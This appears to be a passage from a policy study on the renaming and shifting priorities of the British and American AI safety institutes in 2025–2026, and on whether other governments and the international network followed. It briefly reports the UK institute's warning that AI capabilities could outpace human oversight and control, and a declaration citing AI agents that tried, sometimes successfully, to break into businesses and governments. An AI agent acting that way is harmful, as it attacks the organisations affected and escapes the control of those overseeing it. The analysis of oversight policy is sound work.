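The research agenda the institute published in May 2025 was broader than its new name suggests. It covered cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse, as well as AI systems that escape human control, manipulation of users and the resilience of society. Much of the agenda dealt with remedies, such as stronger safeguards and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund of about £15 million.

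The British change of 2025 was mostly a reframing. The list of declared risks became shorter and no longer included bias, but it still included loss of control, which most worried the institute's founders. The institute also gained a team on crime.

### Standards and innovation in the United States

The American change went further than the UK's. By March 2025, NIST had revised its agreement with members of the institute's consortium, removing references to AI safety and fairness and adding a mention of reducing "ideological bias". The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February.

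Robertson reports in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* that the renamed center's purposes included ensuring "US dominance" of AI standards. In a statement on 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused unnamed officials of having used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including any hidden weaknesses or foreign influence in them, and oppose what the administration saw as burdensome foreign rules on American technology. The founding documents had not emphasised either of these tasks.

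The center's published work soon reflected the first of these additions. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, resistance to attack and how often they repeated the Chinese government's positions. Unlike the cyber and software tests, the test of political content would not have fitted easily into the institute's earlier reports. The US kept testing dangerous capabilities after dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name, but it now also used those tests as evidence in a competition with China.

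### Departures, silence and a third name

The larger changes of 2026 began while the institute was still called CAISI. In April, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, in which the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

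That person was Chris Fall, who according to MeriTalk had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he had resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no details about why he left. It named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head.

Between these departures, the administration told the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. According to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026), an unsigned news tracker and so a weaker source, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials responsible,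 and the halt was to last until the government had carried out an executive order on AI security that Trump signed on 2 June.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, used his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to ask about the reports of a halt on 26 June. He addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rather than to the commerce secretary. He pointed out that the June order instructed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency.

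The halt does not seem to have been complete at first, since the institute's evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 followed in July. The halt may have covered only American models, or it may not have taken effect immediately.

The administration also withheld its rules for testing. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it by 10 September, CBS News found. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the framework. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

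The third name came from Trump, who told technology executives on 29 September that his government would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" because there was nothing artificial about it. *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as calling it "superior intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort to change how the public sees the technology. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the label more aspirational than accurate.

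The label applies across the federal government, so little can be inferred from it about the institute. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026 but still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The institute was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. The new name kept "standards" and "innovation", and no change of tasks is known to have come with it. The changes that mattered had come between April and June, although autumn 2026 would look like the institute's second major turning point if the coding relied on names.

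### Moving towards the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Burns arrived and left. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

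The Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, cited two former officials who said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The institute still formally belonged to the Commerce Department, so coders should record the formal and actual reporting lines separately.

### The UK institute and the prime minister

Britain's institute kept its name in 2026 but moved closer to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would give up two full-time roles, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She had therefore been helping to run the testing while advising the prime minister on how to respond to the results. As vice-chair, she also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security.

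It is not quite clear which department is now in charge of the UK institute. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government, announced Leung's appointment and published the renewed partnership with Canada. It also published, jointly with a new department for business, innovation, science and trade, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the AI minister, who now has a seat in the cabinet. Yet in late November the institute's website still listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The right code for the reporting line is "unclear" until a formal document names the department.

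In a speech, Kanishka Narayan gave the British institute a significant part in developing technical standards, ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In 2024, Britain had left this work to a separate hub. The change makes the British and American institutes a little more alike, although Britain never put "standards" in its institute's name.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter dated 29 November, is the best evidence of the institute's current concerns. Burnham read out two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The institute's two directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They could not tell whether AI would eventually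 build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. The institute was still using the language of AI safety 21 months after dropping the word "safety" from its name.

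Burnham answered with four principles. People must keep control of AI systems, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI must serve good ends. He suggested these experts might work inside the companies. He also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, with creating the institute, which suggests it has survived changes of government without becoming one party's project.

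| | UK, February 2025 | UK, late 2026 | US, June 2025 | US, during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Declared risks | Bias dropped | Loss of control prominent | National security risks and foreign AI | Unclear |
| Tasks | Criminal misuse added | Standards role added | Foreign models and foreign rules added | Unclear, framework unpublished |
| Staff | Mostly the same | Technology chief became vice-chair | First director had left | Two directors left |
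| Reporting line | Same | Unclear | Same | Moving to the White House |
| Published work | Mostly the same | Continuing | Comparisons with Chinese models added | Stopped by August |

### Independence and influence

Critics of the American arrangement fear that political officials will change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry, on subjects including cyber attacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out such policy in the public interest. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

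Others reply that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department has little influence, and that being close to the president could bring it attention and perhaps money. Test results are useful only if they reach people who can act on them, and on security matters those people mostly work in or near the White House. The Commerce Department was never neutral either, because part of its job is to promote American business.

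Britain's example shows that an institute can gain influence by being close to government. The prime minister quoted the British institute's letter in parliament the day after it arrived, which few research bodies can expect. His office also published the whole letter, so outsiders can check whether he represented it fairly. The American institute has moved closer to the centre of power, but its reports have disappeared, so outsiders have lost the easiest way to find out whether anyone is interfering with them.

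The British case does not prove independence, because the letter helped Burnham launch a policy he had been preparing for the G20. Nobody outside knows how he would have treated a letter that conflicted with his plans. A harder test in either country would be a published finding that a favoured domestic company's model was dangerous, at a time when the government wanted it released.

The order of events in Washington supports the critics. If the reports are accurate, White House officials removed a director and stopped publication before the plan to move staff became public. The promised increases in influence and money may still come, but by November they had mostly not appeared, and the institute had no permanent director.

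### Seventeen days in September and October

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to Cairncross's office. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had the right to go first "because they're American companies".

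This makes some sense, because a government will want to repair its own systems before more people get access to a new model that can find weaknesses in software. But the UK institute was a close partner with long experience of handling unreleased models, and a delay also kept its findings from the Americans.

The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the British must not have waited long, since they had early access to Anthropic's original Mythos model. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, went only to American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others, and the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his testers did not have the new model.

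The White House had made only an informal request, but the companies had recent reason to think carefully before refusing it. In June the US government had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, citing national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the company responded by disabling both models for all its customers.

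On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer line on international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The reason for the reversal is not public. It may have been British diplomacy or American agencies' interest in the British results.

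Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The British testers were probably without new models for longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

The dispute showed that the UK institute needs the consent of both the companies and their home government. An institute can earn a developer's trust through years of careful work and still lose access because of a decision neither of them took part in.

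Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to compel access, and Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Such a law could bar a company from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but it could not make an American company break American export controls. The company would probably release the model elsewhere first, so British testers would be examining a model that attackers in other countries could already use.

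The institute could also become less dependent on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of independent testers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and work on ways to identify and trace AI agents. They argue that a body from outside the two AI superpowers can act as an impartial mediator. Helping the testing industry would go beyond the institute's present remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to change its mandate again, though they might not need to change its name.

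## Whether other countries followed the UK and US changes

Britain and the United States renamed their institutes in 2025, which provides a second way to test why the institutes spread. If other governments founded institutes to resemble these two leaders, they should now copy the new names and aims, which is far easier than founding an institute. If they wanted partners, they could keep their own names but would have to adjust whatever they share with the two leaders, above all the Network. If they founded institutes because of what they learned from the first ones, they should change only where results gave them a reason. Neither leader has published evidence that an institute for security or standards works better than one for safety.

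The UK moved towards "security" and the US towards "standards and innovation", so a government that wanted to resemble both had no single model to copy. When a government changes nothing, that alone doesn't show whether it is acting out of habit or has studied the evidence and seen no reason to change.

### Names and priorities since early 2025

The table below lists each follower's name and shows whether its work or stated priorities moved towards security, standards or national competitiveness between early 2025 and late 2026. The US institute's name and priorities changed together. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes the new name as a sign of a deeper change in priorities.

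South Korea is giving security a larger role in its AI policy but has kept "safety" in its institute's name. On 8 September 2026, the country's National AI Strategy Committee announced that security would become a basic principle at every stage of AI, from developing a model to running it (박종진, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*).

| Adopter | Name | Did priorities move? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
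| Australia | "Safety", chosen in November 2025 | Partly: closer work with cyber agencies planned | Information Age |
| Canada | "Safety", unchanged | Partly: security and standards in its partnership with Britain | Cabinet Office |
| EU | "AI Office", unchanged | No: towards enforcing the AI Act | 高雅 |
| France | "Evaluation and security", unchanged | No clear change | AISI |
| India | "Safety", no change known | Unclear | Vaishnaw's announcement of January 2025 |
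| Japan | "Safety", unchanged | Partly: tests for misuse of frontier models planned | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | "Safety", unchanged | No clear change | AISI |
| South Korea | "Safety", unchanged | Partly: national policy towards security | 김; 박종진 |

No follower is known to have renamed its institute. The Indian entry is the weakest, because it rests on the founding announcement and not on a recent document. France and the EU never used "AI safety" in their titles and so had nothing to drop. That leaves six institutes that could have followed the leaders. If each had an independent chance q of dropping the word (or, in Australia's case, of avoiding it), the chance that none would do so is:

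(1 − q)⁶

With q at 40%, this probability is about 5%, so a strong pull to imitate is hard to reconcile with the record. With q at 20%, it is 26%, so a weak pull remains quite possible. Leaving out India raises the 5% figure to 8%. The governments also watch one another, and if each was waiting for another to move first, the six cases provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

Translation makes some entries less certain than they look. The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, as can *Sicherheit* in German and 安全 in Chinese. France announced its institute two weeks before Britain adopted "security", so it was not following Britain. The two words in the name of Germany's planned "AI Safety and Security Institute" may only be a way of translating *Sicherheit*, rather than a compromise between the old and new British names. Korean usually separates the two ideas,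 so the difference between Korea's entries in the two columns is real. The institute's name contains 안전 (safety), while the committee's plan is about 보안 (security in the sense of protecting systems and information).

### Why the old names survived

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name and more than five months after the United States dropped "safety" from its own. Australia had no existing name to keep, so its choice of the original name is strong evidence against the idea that governments copy whatever the leading countries are currently doing.

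Australia's choice of name could still reflect emulation if it was copying the wider group of institutes and not the two founders. By then Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India all had institutes with nearly the same title, and "AI safety institute" had become the ordinary term for such a body. Australia fits Holzinger and Knill's version of imitation, in which the pull grows with the number of adopters, better than Shipan and Volden's, in which a government copies a leader quickly or not at all. The ministers' briefing also referred to promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, where the agreed texts were about safety.

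South Korea may have kept its institute's name because the AI Basic Act provides for an AI safety institute, so a new title could require an amendment. Britain's institute has no basis in statute, and ministers could rename it in a press release. The legal explanation works less well for Singapore, where IMDA created the institute by designation and could presumably rename it the same way. Institutes everywhere also have a weaker reason to keep their names, because they would have to explain a new one to all the companies and foreign partners they have signed agreements with, and would gain little if their work stayed the same.

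### The Network's new name

The members did change their shared name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Sources date the change anywhere from late 2025 to February 2026, but the UK government announced it in a press release of 9 December 2025, which said that a meeting in San Diego the week before had "confirmed" it. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the British institute's own statement to Monday 8 December. The AI Security Institute published a later post about the meeting, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, in February 2026, and some readers may have taken it for the announcement. The word "confirmed" suggests that the members had agreed to the change before they met, but the date of that agreement is not public.

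It is also not public who asked for the Network to drop "safety" from its name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) draws on a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The US is an obvious candidate, since its government had removed the word at home, chaired the Network from the start and hosted the meeting. Britain is another, since it had also dropped the word and became the Network's coordinator as part of the same changes.

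The network of AI safety institutes may have changed its name to keep the United States as a member. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership in the network among the Trump administration's policies, alongside tests for national security risks and risk management for AI in federal agencies. The administration had taken "safety" out of its own institute's name, so it would have found it awkward to belong to a network of AI safety institutes. But this is an inference from motive, and no published record of the negotiations supports it.

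There was also the innocent reason that the old title no longer described the membership very well. Of the ten members in December 2025, only Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea clearly had a body with "safety" in its name. Britain, the US, France and the EU did not, and Kenya's position was unclear.

The new wording let the members agree on methods without agreeing on which dangers matter. In the mission statement of 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had described its members as organisations that aim to "advance AI safety" and to suggest ways of reducing harm. The points of consensus from San Diego contain no such aim. The members agreed that evaluators should:

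- state what a test is for before they run it
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts
- estimate uncertainty
- describe each test separately, with headline findings that a non-specialist can follow
- consider different languages and cultures

A government worried about loss of control could sign this list, and so could one that mainly wants its companies to sell more software.

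The disagreement came up again over the purpose of tests. Discussions in San Diego left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. For example, an evaluator with a risk model for cyber attacks would have to explain how a high score on hacking puzzles could lead to damage to a hospital. Supporters thought risk models keep tests tied to concrete scenarios. Others pointed out that some tests, such as those on public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all.

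AISI reports that by July 2026 three members had each written about one of the five open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them. Canada argued for being as open as possible while withholding material such as biological and cyber test data and details of successful jailbreaks. France advised evaluators with few resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. AISI lists no similar paper on risk models or on how flexible report templates should be.

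The Network's joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 were already mostly about how to test, so the renaming probably did not cause this focus on method. The members chose a name that suited the work they were already doing.

Coordination explains the episode better than emulation does. Five governments accepted a shared title without "safety" but kept the word in their own institutes' names, as one would expect of partners who adjust a joint arrangement to keep it going. If they had wanted to look like Britain or the US, they would probably have renamed their own institutes first. A powerful member may have pressured the others, but nobody has shown who did so or how.

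### Security as a response to incidents

Four of the countries that had followed Britain also moved partly towards security, but mostly in 2026, more than a year after Britain renamed its institute. Japan had followed the original 2023 announcements within weeks. The longer delay this time suggests that these governments may not have been copying Britain again.

The Korean plan also differs from Britain's in focus. The British institute studies misuse and loss of control, while much of the Korean plan is about protecting AI systems and using AI for defence. A special committee will write a Korean framework for AI cyber security that is meant to be compatible with foreign ones. The strategy committee has already produced a roadmap for continuously reporting and fixing security weaknesses. It also wants a law on defence AI, AI models built for military use, and five centres where the armed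 forces can share data and try out applications. The same announcement also covers competitiveness, with a plan to develop AI companies worth more than $10 billion by 2030. No known part of the plan gives the safety institute a new mandate.

The committee announced this 16 days before the Medicare breach became public, so that breach can't explain it. But OpenAI had confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and AI models had become much better at finding software flaws. Shared threats like these would push many governments towards security, whatever Britain called its institute. Australia shifted towards security after an incident on its own systems.

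Canada's choice of words depended on its partners. According to the Cabinet Office, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called together ministers from like-minded countries in September 2026 to discuss "AI safety". On 13 October, Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 "Science of AI Safety" partnership as one on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's announcement, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), also uses "security", the British term. Four weeks later, Canada joined France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in the "Paris call for AI safety and security".

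Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the first signatories of the international declaration on AI safety and security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The US and China did not sign, and Britain was not in the first group either. The article links the leaders' concern to AI agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to break into businesses and governments.

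Some of Canada's shift was still joint work with the countries that changed first. The renewed partnership provides for sensitive reports to be shared through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US. In June 2026 Britain and Canada had used the alliance's cyber security partnership to call on organisations to act on AI-related cyber risks. Australia is also a member, but Japan and South Korea are not, so the alliance can explain only part of the pattern.

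### "Super intelligence" abroad

The American attempt to rename AI is an unusually open test of whether other countries will follow the US, because its president asked them to. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump said that all American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now use "super" instead of "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes him as adding, "Let's see if I have any power."

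The administration then ordered diplomats who deal with international organisations to use the term "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). In October, a State Department cable extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

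No other government is known to have adopted the US term "Super Intelligence". When the US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI" (三村, 2026, *米中、AIインシデントの連絡チャネル設置で合意*). California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same official web pages in Washington. The president's order defines the new term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, so it changes only the name.

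The International Monetary Fund came closest to conceding. B.T.'s *USA vil have internationale partnere til at bruge ordet superintelligens* (2026) reports that the US Treasury called the new term a clear priority for the fund's October statement, and would not say whether the US would refuse to sign without it. The final text, which the committee's chair said all members had agreed, refers to "advanced intelligence technologies". The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026) notes that the text does not mention artificial intelligence. The other members turned down the American term but gave up their own, much as the Network's members had settled on "measurement, evaluation and science".

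The administration hopes other countries will adopt the term through the G20, whose leaders meet in Miami in December under an American presidency. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Burnham promised at the United Nations in September to make the technology central to it. When the Cabinet Office reported that promise in October, it still called the technology "AI".
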